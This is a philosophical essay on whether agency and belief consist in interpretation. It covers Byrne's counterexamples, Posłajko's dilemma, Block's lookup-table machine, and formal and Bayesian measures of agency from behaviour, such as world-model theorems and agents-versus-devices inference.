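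An endless series like this can be harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on, but the rain doesn't depend on our reaching the end. Such a series is harmful only if each fact holds because of the next one. Imagine a queue of people with no money, each of whom can lend ten pounds only after borrowing it from the person behind. However long the queue is, nobody gets ten pounds. So the regress threatens the claim that every belief consists in what some interpreter would believe, but not Byrne's formula as a statement of when people have beliefs.

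Dennett tried to explain our beliefs and desires partly by what natural selection designed us to do. He also thought that saying what an organism is designed to do involves taking the intentional stance towards "Mother Nature". Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, leave open whether this is circular. Their main objection is that taking a stance can't create a fact. For example, we could tell a story in which Father Erosion wants to wash the soil away and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him, but the story wouldn't give forests the function of preventing soil erosion if they didn't already have it.

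Dennett's best reply is probably that by taking the intentional stance, we find patterns that are already there. This avoids the regress, because the chess player in the Game of Life would exist even if nobody took the stance towards it. But it also means that the interpreter contributes much less to making something an agent.

Curry gives the interpreter a larger role. Curry thinks people interpret one another using models, which are working conceptions of what someone with a certain belief would tend to do, think and feel. To have a belief is to fit such a model well enough. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (2023), Curry accepts that there could be no beliefs without actual interpreters who have these models. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing could digest it, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. Similarly, people would have the same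 tendencies to act and think without interpreters, but there would be no reason to call any set of those tendencies a belief.

One objection is that our ancestors must have had beliefs before they could learn to interpret each other. Curry replies that when we picture these ancestors as believers, we are applying our own models to them. If we set those models aside, we can just as easily picture creatures with tendencies that became beliefs only when interpretation began.

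Even so, having a model of what other people are like seems to be a mental state. If it were a belief in Curry's sense, the regress would start again. Curry can avoid this because he applies interpretivism only to the beliefs we attribute in everyday life, not to the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. An interpreter's model could consist of inner states that don't depend on interpretation. That would stop the regress, but only by relying on facts about the interpreter that a realist would recognise.

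### Believers whom an ideal interpreter would misread

Byrne's formula allows ordinary people to be mistaken, because they aren't ideal interpreters. But it implies that an ideal interpreter can't be mistaken, and Byrne describes several cases in which she would be.

You are walking alone through a forest, thinking about a philosophy book, when you glimpse a rabbit. You have seen so many rabbits that you don't slow down or turn your head. By the end of the walk you have forgotten it, and if asked, you would sincerely say you hadn't seen any rabbits. For a moment you certainly believed there was a rabbit ahead. But an interpreter who watched the whole walk would have no reason to attribute this belief to you, since you behaved exactly as you would have if you had missed the rabbit.

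Even if an interpreter looked inside your head and found an image of a rabbit on your retina and some distinctive activity in your brain, we couldn't know just by reflecting on the concept of belief that she would draw the right conclusion. And if the belief simply were that brain activity, we wouldn't need an interpreter to explain what the belief was.

What you would have done shows that you had the belief. If you had met a hunter a moment later, and you were a helpful person who disliked rabbits, you would have told him where the rabbit was. So the interpreter has to know what you would have done as well as what you did. Byrne objects that this makes the interpreter very different from the people she is supposed to idealise. Neither someone using the intentional stance nor an anthropologist visiting an unfamiliar tribe has vast knowledge of what people would do, beyond anything they could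 learn by watching.

Byrne's other cases are stranger:

- A believer gives off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near. We can't just ask what the interpreter would conclude if there were no rays, because some of the believer's beliefs might produce them, and without the rays he might not have those beliefs.
- A believer is invisible, or too small to see, or so large that nobody can observe more than a little of him.
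- A believer with extraordinary senses has overwhelming evidence that nobody is observing him, and so believes that nobody is. An interpreter who tried to observe him, however discreetly, would change his mind, so she could never find him with this belief.

These three cases cause trouble for Dennett, whose interpreter has to observe her subject. Davidson's interpreter could perhaps work from a written record in another room. Byrne considers an amendment, suggested by some of Wright's work, that limits the formula to what people would believe if an interpreter were present. This handles the believer who can't be observed without changing his mind, but it leaves out everyone whom nobody is interpreting, and it doesn't solve the case of the rays.

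A more cautious interpretivist could claim only that the beliefs the interpreter attributes are real, and allow that she may miss others. Byrne thinks this fails too. A man looks at a cup in good light, says there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He might still think the cup is an illusion set up to trick him, and be playing along to hide that he has noticed. To rule this out, the interpreter would again have to know what he would do in other circumstances.

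It is easier to say that someone has a mind than to say exactly what she believes. The walker is obviously an agent, whether or not anyone finds out about the rabbit, and so is the man with the cup. Byrne considers a version of interpretivism on which something is a thinking being if an ideal interpreter would judge that it is one. He isn't convinced that this is true, but he grants that interpretivists can make it very hard to refute with counterexamples. This is the version that matters for deciding which things are agents, and the rabbit case does little to undermine it. A thinker too small to observe doesn't refute it either, because the claim is only that the interpreter's judgement is enough.

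### Posłajko's dilemma

As Mölder explains it, Posłajko's dilemma is about how capable the interpreter should be. If she has ordinary abilities and her interpretations settle what people believe, she can't make mistakes. If she is ideal, she knows so much that her judgements may have little in common with the ones people normally make.

Jackman points out in *Interpretivism and “Canonical” Ascriptions* that an ordinary attribution can be true because it matches the ideal interpreter's, even if the person who made it had much less evidence. Similarly, a child can guess the right answer to a sum without being able to work it out.

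Jackman also doubts that ideal interpretations would be very remote from ours. If an ideal interpreter disagreed with us, she would presumably know some fact that we didn't or have a more consistent account of the facts we shared. Either would give us a reason to change our minds. So the second half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks, at least for interpretivists who don't require a single best interpretation.

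Mölder's standard of canonical ascription avoids both halves of the dilemma, because ordinary people can meet it but can also fail to. Jackman notes that the evidence includes facts about a person's dispositions, which should help with the rabbit example. Someone who guessed that the walker had seen the rabbit would be right, because the walker would have told a hunter about it.

Posłajko still asks what interpretation contributes. A boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across. People chose that figure, but nobody thinks that classifying rocks helps to make them boulders. Mölder replies that once people have fixed the figure, they can tell whether a rock is a boulder just by measuring it. Even after we agree on what "belief" means, someone still has to work out what a person believes by fitting together evidence about what she did, what she could see and what else she thinks. No set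 of rules fully captures how to do this, so Mölder concludes that we can't leave the interpreter out of an account of belief.

Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, asks whether this is a difference in what beliefs are or only in how hard they are to identify. The objection is strong. A doctor may need years of experience to recognise a rare disease from confusing symptoms, and may be unable to state a rule for doing so, but the fact that the doctor would diagnose the disease isn't what makes the patient have it. Mölder can answer that diseases have something underlying their symptoms and that, in his view, beliefs don't. But then his argument depends on there being nothing else for belief to consist in, not on how difficult interpretation is.

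Curry rejects the choice between ordinary and ideal judgements because he thinks beliefs depend on people's models, not on their judgements. Suppose George pretends to be a vegetarian on moral grounds to impress his new boss, Nadia. He condemns factory farming and refuses meat whenever she is around, so she concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. But on her own model of that belief, someone who held it would also avoid burgers when alone and would mean what he said about farming. George doesn't fit that model, so Nadia is wrong by her own standard, and we can explain why without appealing to an ideal interpreter.

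This answers the charge that no attribution could be false, but it allows mistakes only about whether someone fits a model, and people can have different models. In *Interpretivism and norms* (2020), Curry describes a priest and a deacon discussing a parishioner. She says at Bible study that she is not so sure about Easter, but she goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The two men agree about everything she does and feels. The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection. The priest thinks taking part in the life of the church is the best sign of belief, and concludes that she does. Curry thinks both may be right, each relative to his own model.

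That seems tolerable for a divided parishioner, but it is much harder to accept when the question is whether someone is an agent at all. If a slaveholder's model of a thinking being required fluency in his own language, a woman he had enslaved might not fit it. We want to say that his model is wrong, not just that she doesn't fit it. Curry does require a model to describe how somebody would act, think and feel if they took the world to be a certain way, so a village couldn't make its doll a believer by deciding that believers are things with painted faces. But this requirement doesn't obviously rule out the slaveholder's model, whose conditions are too strict.

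Posłajko also asks why we need the models if George's dispositions already settle whether he fits them. Curry answers that nothing else groups the dispositions together. Avoiding burgers, wincing at pictures of abattoirs and arguing with butchers are very different behaviours, and they count as signs of one belief only because our models connect them. This could be true even if interpretation has little power, since the models might only group dispositions that George would have anyway, as people group stars into constellations.

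### Two people and two puppets

People who worry that attribution leaves no room for error often imagine a single interpreter who can't be wrong. A community seems safer, because its members can correct one another. Brandom's scorekeepers, for instance, often disagree about what somebody has promised. An invented example shows how far this helps.

Ana and Ben are people, and each would count the other as an agent. Punch and Judy are puppets, and their builder has given each a recorded statement that the other is an agent. For simplicity, suppose that a recording counts as a verdict and that these are the only verdicts any of the four would give.

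Call a set stable if it contains exactly the things that at least one of its members would count as agents. There are sixteen possible sets, including the empty one, and four of them are stable:

- the empty set, which has no members to count anything as an agent, and so contains everything it should;
- Ana and Ben;
- Punch and Judy;
- all four.

None of the other sets is stable. Ana alone isn't, because she would count Ben as an agent, though he isn't in the set, and nobody in it would count her. Ana, Ben and Punch together aren't, because Punch would count Judy, who isn't in the set, and nobody in it would count Punch.

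We want to count only Ana and Ben as agents, but the pattern of verdicts gives no reason to, because it would be the same if we swapped Ana with Punch and Ben with Judy. So any rule based only on who vouches for whom must treat the two pairs alike. For example, choosing the smallest stable set makes nobody an agent, while choosing the largest makes everybody one.

The puppets only play recordings, so they aren't really judging anything, but we can't yet use that fact to rule them out. If mutual attribution is all that makes something an agent, we have to know which things are agents before we can tell whose verdicts are real judgements and whose are only noise. If we started with Punch and Judy as the agents, the people's verdicts would count as noise.

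A bigger community doesn't help, because the builder could make a thousand puppets that all vouch for one another. Making the people better informed about each other doesn't help much either, because one person's mistake about a puppet can rule out the right answer. Suppose that Ana still counts Ben but also mistakenly counts Punch. The correct set, Ana and Ben, is then no longer stable, because Ana counts something outside it. The only stable sets left are the empty set, the two puppets, and all four.

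### Adding a test

To separate the people from the puppets, we need to add a test that doesn't depend on their verdicts. Suppose a thing belongs in the set only if it passes the test and at least one member would count it as an agent. If Ana and Ben pass and the puppets fail, the only stable sets are the empty one and the pair of people, even if Ana mistakes Punch for an agent. We can then choose the larger set without including the puppets.

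The test could concern behaviour. Ana would eventually notice if someone replaced Ben with a waxwork, and would stop counting him as an agent, but Punch would go on vouching for Judy even if someone replaced her with a coat stand. Posłajko suggests a more general test of this kind for belief, on which genuine believers have the dispositions that go with belief as part of a much richer web of other dispositions. A robot that can answer questions and clean floors may seem to have beliefs, but we can doubt that it does if it shows no sign of motives or plans of its own.

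Alternatively, we could look inside and find that Punch contains a recording, while Ana has some way of comparing what she sees with what she expects. Byrne points out that interpretivists can let their interpreter know inner facts like these, as long as the facts don't include what anyone believes or wants. We could also look at the past and find that the builder made the puppets to vouch for each other whatever happened, while Ana and Ben learned whom to treat as agents partly by getting it wrong.

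These facts don't depend on what anyone attributes to anything, so a realist could use the same tests. To see what attribution adds, suppose that a third person, Cora, passes the test but has lived alone since infancy, and nobody, including Cora, would count her as an agent. The test alone would include her, but also requiring that somebody count her as an agent would exclude her. For minimal agency, excluding her is clearly a mistake. It is less clearly a mistake if we are asking who can make a promise, since a promise needs someone to accept it.

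The view that mutual attribution is enough to make agents therefore avoids the regress but not the other two charges. The members of a group can all attribute agency to one another at once, so nobody has to be an agent before the others. But puppets can do this as well as people can, and the definition gives us no starting point for telling them apart. The view also leaves too little room for error. When one member's verdict is enough, as in the example, no member can wrongly count something as an agent. If it took a majority, individuals could be wrong, but the majority couldn't.

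The philosophers who defend the social-practice view all add further conditions to this simple version. These conditions help only if we can check them without already knowing who the agents are. McGeer's agents change what they do when others correct them, which we can observe. Brandom's agents have to acknowledge their commitments and act on them. If acknowledging a commitment is just another thing that scorekeepers attribute to each other, the builder can give the puppets recordings for that too. To avoid counting the puppets as agents, Brandom needs to rely on what his agents reliably do, and not only on the score that others keep.

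Interpretivists who require only that attribution be possible do better. A puppet doesn't become interpretable as an agent because another puppet calls it one, so attributions of agency can be false. These interpretivists face the regress only if they say that all belief, including the interpreter's, consists in interpretation. Curry has the most trouble allowing for mistaken attributions, since nobody's model can be wrong in the way a judgement can. Mölder avoids this problem but has yet to show that interpretation creates beliefs rather than just finding them.

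## Could something behave exactly like an agent and not be one?

People would quickly realize that Punch and Judy aren't agents, because each has only one recorded line. But a builder could keep adding lines until Punch had a good answer to anything anybody might say. Talking to this puppet would never show that it wasn't a person. We would have to find some other reason to deny that it was an agent, or else accept that it was one.

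### Turing's game and Block's table

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines through conversation. In a passage quoted in *How and Why ChatGPT Failed the Turing Test* (2023), he calls it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a survey such as a Gallup poll, and replaces the question with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, stresses that Turing treated success in this game as enough to show intelligence, but not as necessary for it.

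The game still depends on what a judge believes about the machine, and judges make mistakes. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the example of a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It picked out key words, so if a user mentioned her father, it asked about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A judge might also make the opposite mistake and reject a thinking machine because its style is odd.

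Block therefore considers a better version of the proposal, one without the judge. On this version, intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the ability to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. Block then describes a machine that has this ability.

A huge team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation between two parties in which one party's remarks are all sensible. They keep that party in character by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

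Block's argument is short:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone says to it in the hour.
2. The machine has no thought or reason.
3. So being able to reply sensibly is not enough for thought or reason.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the thing produces it. He rules out only some ways of producing it, so something can be intelligent without working as people do. If friendly Martians wrote good books and made good films, it would be chauvinistic to deny that they think just because their minds worked differently from ours.

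In support of premise 2, Block describes a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white on one board and black on the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. We would stop admiring his chess once we knew this, which suggests we already accept that a brilliant performance can mislead us.

But copying can't be the whole explanation. Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy. Premise 2 rests on how little the machine does, since it only matches one string of letters with another.

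### The size of the table

Premise 1 is harder to accept once we work out how big the table would be. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a hundred words is half a minute of conversation. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible strings of a hundred words is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if we could store one string on each atom, we would need about 10³⁵⁰ universes.

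This is too pessimistic, because nearly all of these strings are gibberish. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates that each word of ordinary English carries about five bits of information, so there are only about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, likely strings of a hundred words. Block also points out that the machine needs to store only one reply to each remark. If the other person supplies half of the words, about 10⁷⁵ entries are enough. The universe has enough atoms to store these at one entry per atom, but they would cover only half a minute of conversation and leave out even slightly unusual remarks. A full minute would need about 10¹⁵⁰ entries.

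Shieber calculates the longest conversation that such a machine could hold. If it filled the universe and stored one bit in every 10⁻¹⁰⁵ cubic metres or so, far denser than any real memory, it could talk for 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older, and so a thousand times the volume, would add only about half a second, because each extra second of talk makes the table roughly 100,000 times bigger. Replies also can't travel faster than light, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic memory would last less than six seconds.

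So if something that fits in a room talks sensibly for an hour, it isn't using Block's table. This is a good defence of behaviour as evidence. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot think it is all Turing needed, since he claimed only that in the actual world a machine that does well in the game thinks, not that this is true in every possible world.

However, the reply works only if sensible conversation is a sign of thought rather than what thought consists in. Someone who defines thinking as the capacity to converse can't appeal to the size of the universe. A definition of a triangle that also covered some squares would be wrong even if nobody could ever draw those squares. Block accepts that the machine may be impossible to build but says it only has to be logically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible, for example, the whole table might fit inside a skull.

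We might still question our reaction to such a machine, because we probably picture a filing cabinet, which obviously doesn't think. Nobody has experience of an object with 10¹⁵⁰ parts that answers every question well.

### A body without a brain

Peacocke extends the example from conversation to everything a person does. He imagines a brainless body that a computer on Mars controls using a finite list of responses. Block argues for the same extension with a Martian whose eyes send its brain grids of black and white dots. Such a Martian could still be intelligent, but its eyes can deliver only finitely many pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of pictures. The list would be even longer than the table of conversations, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possibilities for a single picture of only a thousand dots.

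Peacocke's argument has the same form as Block's. He argues that the body, which he calls "just a Martian marionette", behaves like a person but has no beliefs or desires, so behaving like a person is not enough for having them.

Much of the example's force comes from the word "marionette", which suggests that someone is pulling the strings. A person in the next room controls the radio-operated puppet, and hears each question before answering it. But Peacocke's body responds according to the list, and no Martian needs to be watching it. If we shrink the computer and put it in the skull, as Byrne suggests, nothing controls the body from outside, and the only reason left to deny it beliefs is that it runs on a list. So Peacocke's example doesn't give us an argument independent of Block's.

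It is a better example for thinking about agency, though, because the body does more than talk. It gets out of the way of cars, looks for food when it is short of energy, and tries the back door when the front door is locked. That makes it a minimal agent on Dung's definition, but an imitation on Davoody Beni's, because it never models what would happen if it acted differently. Even if Peacocke is right that the body has no beliefs, whether it is an agent depends on how much we think agency requires.

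### Crediting the people who compiled the table

Many people say that the programmers of Block's machine did its thinking, and Block agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, the programmers can say which of their colleagues thought of it. This isn't true of every designed machine. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its solutions would be its own, just as a child's solutions are her own even though her parents helped to make her clever.

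Interpretivists may welcome this reply, because they already attribute the radio-controlled puppet's opinions to its operator. But the operator is controlling the puppet as it acts, while the programmer of Block's machine wrote its answers years ago. Suppose you type that your house is on fire and the machine answers "Get out now!" The programmer doesn't know about your fire and isn't trying to save you, and she may be dead. Her intelligence explains why the answer is good, but she isn't acting now. If the machine isn't acting either, then nobody is telling you to get out.

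The reply also makes thinking depend on where behaviour comes from, so two things that behave alike could differ in whether they think. And it doesn't cover the table that came together by accident. If that machine doesn't think either, the reason must be something about how it works.

McDermott argues that a table might not need any thinking authors. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers often speed up a program by having it look up results it would otherwise have to calculate. In principle, automatic rules could extend this until the whole model became a table, without anyone imagining a single conversation. McDermott says that if we were willing to credit the original model with mental states, we should do the same for the optimised version. He thinks we go wrong by concentrating on the trivial program that searches the table and forgetting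 the table itself.

This shows that premise 2 isn't as obvious as it looks. But making a program faster is only guaranteed to preserve its answers. A printed table of logarithms gives the same results as a program that calculates them, but someone who uses the table isn't calculating logarithms. If thinking is more like calculating than like having the right answer, Aunt Bertha may have stopped thinking at some point during the optimisation. McDermott concludes that we can't dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent, which seems fair.

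### Letting the interpreter look inside

Interpretivists can also accept premise 2 and say that a suitable interpreter would agree with it. Byrne suggests that if we found out that someone was a hollow shell controlled by Martians, we might stop attributing beliefs to him. Facts like this are defeaters, which cancel an attribution that the behaviour would otherwise support. If there are any defeaters, we can tell the interpreter about them.

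This amendment requires the interpreter to look inside people's heads, which Byrne notes neither Dennett nor Davidson thinks she needs to do. If she does need to, then having beliefs must involve more than being predictable from the intentional stance, because Block's machine is as predictable in this way as Aunt Bertha, at least for an hour.

Block reports an amendment that Dennett suggested, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an explosion in the searching needed as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this gives up the main point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside. He adds that if the method must avoid an explosion altogether, the definition may be too strict, because human brains may only put one off for long enough. If putting it off is enough, a cleverly shortened table might also meet the definition.

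Interpretivists can accept a few defeaters without giving up their view. They only have to rule out some inner facts, whereas realists have to say which inner facts make something an agent. Block says little about what thinking requires beyond a certain "richness" that the machine lacks, so his argument doesn't support any particular realist proposal, such as self-maintenance or models of possible outcomes.

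But the interpretivist still has to explain why finding a lookup table in someone's head would defeat the claim that they think, while finding an unusual blood type would not. Suppose a surgeon finds such a table in the skull of somebody you have known for thirty years. You might decide that you never had a friend, or that friends can work in surprising ways. If ordinary practice settles the matter, as Mölder holds, then either reaction could be correct, depending on how people generally came to respond to such discoveries. Anyone who thinks one reaction would be wrong regardless of how people responded is treating the table as a defeater because of what thinking is, which is a realist's reason.

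Block considers a more extreme case, in which all humans turn out to work like the machine, and he isn't sure what he would say about it. If "intelligence" refers to whatever human brains do, he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent, though he suspects that a lookup table is too simple to be intelligent in any case.

### What success at many goals requires

In these thought experiments, the imitation matches a person perfectly. We could also ask how well something has to perform, and over how wide a range of situations, before it must be built like an agent. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* takes up this question with the working hypothesis that an agent contains a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and some representation of what it values.

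A system can succeed at a narrow task without planning. A robot that keeps its left hand on the wall will find its way out of any maze without loops. Someone who had watched it escape from a thousand such mazes might think it was planning its route, but in a maze with loops it could go round in circles.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that success across a wide enough range of goals does require one of the three ingredients. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another. The agent can always see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of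 success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is between 0 and 1.

In the proof, we offer the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose a door sticks, and we want to know how often it opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm now and then have the door open at most r times in the next hundred pushes, or it can raise its right arm now and then have the door open more than r times in those pushes.

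If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, a competent robot will raise its right arm when r is 10 and its left arm when r is 60. If it always makes the better choice, it will switch arms when r reaches 30. Someone who had never seen the door could find out how often it opens by watching which arm the robot raises as r changes. Repeating this test for every action in every state would give a complete set of probabilities for the environment, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

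If the true probability is p, the estimate will be wrong by at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if p is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. If n is 10,001, the error is at most 0.7 percentage points. So even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information about its environment if it does reasonably well at long enough goals.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

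They proved that agents concerned only with the next step don't need a world model. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and its choices needn't reveal how likely that action is to work.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't always see what state they are in. This version requires δ to be less than a half. A robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

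The theorem gives realists more than a convenient description of behaviour. Economists and philosophers have long known that they can attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose choices are consistent in certain ways. But Richens and colleagues point out that this may be possible even for something that acts purely at random, so it doesn't show that the thing has learned anything. Their own method recovers facts about the environment, and it would get them wrong if the agent's choices didn't depend on those facts.

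However, the theorem concerns only what the agent does, so it doesn't rule out a machine that looks up the best action for every goal and history in a table. The same questions would recover the same probabilities from that machine. An astronomer could likewise work out a good deal about the moon from a book of tide tables, but the book doesn't use a model of the moon to predict anything. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that agents use the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what an agent knows. Cifuentes adds that an agent that can't see everything may reach a goal without knowing it.

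Narrow imitators can also pass parts of the test, because the proof requires success on only a small selection of goals. A robot could answer all the questions about the door using a list of a hundred entries, each either "left" or "right", and an instruction to keep pushing. We would correctly conclude that the list contains information about the door, but the robot might be unable to do anything else.

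No finite number of tests can show whether a sealed box works out its answers or looks them up in a table, unless we also know something about the size of the program inside. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows how to calculate the minimum size of such a table, which needs an entry for every question and every answer in the tests. If we ask m questions and all the questions and answers are different, the table takes up at least 2m log₂(2m) bits, even with the most efficient code. So if we know that the program is only a million bits long, about 31,400 correct answers are enough to show that it isn't just a table. People and language models could receive far more different inputs than they have room to store, so they can't be pure tables either.

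A program that is too short to be a table must exploit some regularity in the task, as the robot in the maze does. Making the tasks more varied should rule out tricks that work in only one kind of environment. But nobody has proved that a short program that succeeds in enough environments must contain a model, a planner and a set of values. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* says the idea is not yet precise enough to count as a conjecture. It adds that proving a completely different structure could do equally well would be just as exciting as proving that none could.

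## Measuring from behaviour whether a system is an agent

Dennett never gave an exact measure of how well the intentional stance works on something, and researchers in AI and cognitive science have since tried to supply one. Some calculate how well describing a system in terms of goals predicts its behaviour. Others change the system's surroundings and see whether it adjusts. All of them have to make choices before they start, so we need to ask how much those choices determine the result.

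### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who treats the system as a device predicts each output directly from what has happened so far, using rules such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". Someone who treats it as an agent supposes that it has a goal, works out which actions would best achieve it, and predicts that the system will usually take one of them.

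The observer doesn't need to know which rule or goal is the right one. She lists many possible devices, gives each a weight, and takes the weighted average of their predictions. She does the same for many possible goals. Let D be the probability that the averaged devices give to everything the system did, and let A be the probability that the averaged agents give to it. If she starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device, Bayes' rule gives

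P(agent | record) = A / (A + D).

An observer should think a system is probably an agent if its behaviour would have surprised her less had she assumed it had a goal.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. A device could react only to what was in the square ahead and to its last move, but this still allowed 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different devices.

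When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device models predicted its path much better than the agent models did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1. They were so high because a device was unlikely to reach that balloon at all. When the triangle moved at random, both kinds of model predicted its path badly, and the probability that it was a device was 92 per cent.

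On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. Agents that always kept the same goal predicted this path much worse than devices did. But when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agents predicted the same path much better than devices did. The result changed only because the researchers had changed their assumptions about agents.

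The experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so it was a puppet. The calculation might show that something with a goal produced the path, but not that the triangle had the goal.

### A thing in a tube

An invented example shows what the odds depend on. A small dark thing sits in a narrow tube with some sugar at the right-hand end. It moves right ten times in a row. It might be an insect that wants the sugar, in which case each move has a probability of 0.9 of being towards the sugar. Or it might be a toy that moves at random, in which case the probability is 0.5. The odds in favour of the insect are

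(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 to 1.

If you first thought the two were equally likely, you should now be 99.7 per cent sure that the thing is an insect.

Now suppose it might also be a toy that always tries to move right and slips one time in ten. Each of the ten moves would have a probability of 0.9 for this toy too, so you can't use them, or more moves of the same kind, to distinguish the toy from the insect. If you began by believing that such toys were ten times as common in tubes as sugar-loving insects, you should still think a toy is ten times as likely after seeing the moves.

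You can tell them apart by moving the sugar to the left-hand end. The insect now moves left with probability 0.9, and the toy with probability 0.1. One move to the left gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the insect, and ten give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1. If the thing keeps moving right, the odds favour the toy just as strongly.

A more complex toy could have a sensor that turns it towards sugar. You would have to change something else to tell it from an agent, for example by blocking the direct route to see whether it finds a way round. But somebody could then build a toy that goes round obstacles.

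Orseau and colleagues discuss a version of this problem. Suppose the observer considers every device that a computer program could describe, and halves a device's weight for each extra bit in its description. Some of these devices are programs that work out how to reach a goal and then do it. If the planning part of such a program takes c bits, then D is always at least A / 2ᶜ. The odds in favour of an agent therefore never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long the observer watches.

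To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to devices that need a lot of computing time. But their method doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so the penalty might make everything look like an agent. They propose giving agents less weight as well to compensate. This may be sensible, but someone who adjusts the weights until the results look right must already have some idea of which things are agents.

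Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. A subjective quantity is different from a relative one, such as velocity. A passenger walking towards the front of a train may be moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and once people agree what they are measuring against, their opinions don't affect the answer. But two people could agree about every move in the tube and what each hypothesis predicts, and still disagree about whether the thing is an insect because they started with different opinions.

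Under this method, even a very simple system can be an agent. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose good moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. So they think there is strong reason to take the intentional stance towards the network, although it only reacts to the position on the board.

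### Finding an interpretation that fits

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether what goes on inside a system is consistent with its being an agent, rather than whether treating it as one leads to better predictions. They admit that this requires a strong assumption, that the observer already knows exactly how the system works.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to choose actions that earn rewards without being able to see the whole state of the world. A doctor who chooses treatments on the basis of symptoms faces a problem of this kind. To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, the observer assigns a belief to each of its internal states. The belief consists of probabilities for the possible hidden states of the world. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

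- Whenever an input changes the machine's internal state, the belief that goes with the new state is the one that Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief and the input.
- The machine's output is always the best action, given its current belief and the rewards.

One of their machines stores a single number between 0 and 1. They interpret this number as the machine's probability that some hidden object is in state 1 and not in state 2. Suppose that the number is 0, so the machine is certain that the object is in state 2. In the problem they use, the machine's next action gives the object an even chance of moving to state 1. A certain signal then arrives with probability 1/5 if the object has moved and 3/5 if it hasn't. If the signal does arrive, Bayes' rule says that the probability of state 1 should now be

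(½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = ¼.

The machine's own rule changes the number from 0 to ¼. The machine also takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher, which is exactly what someone who wanted the most reward should do.

However, neither the hidden object nor the rewards have to exist. The machine never receives a reward, and its beliefs can be completely wrong about its real surroundings as long as they change in the right way. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the world. Biehl and Virgo therefore propose using the word "agent" for a machine together with a problem it solves, not for the machine alone.

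This makes agency relative but not subjective. Whether a machine solves a particular problem is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's prior opinions. The conditions are demanding in one respect, because they require perfect use of Bayes' rule, which people rarely manage. Biehl and Virgo accept that there may be other kinds of agent.

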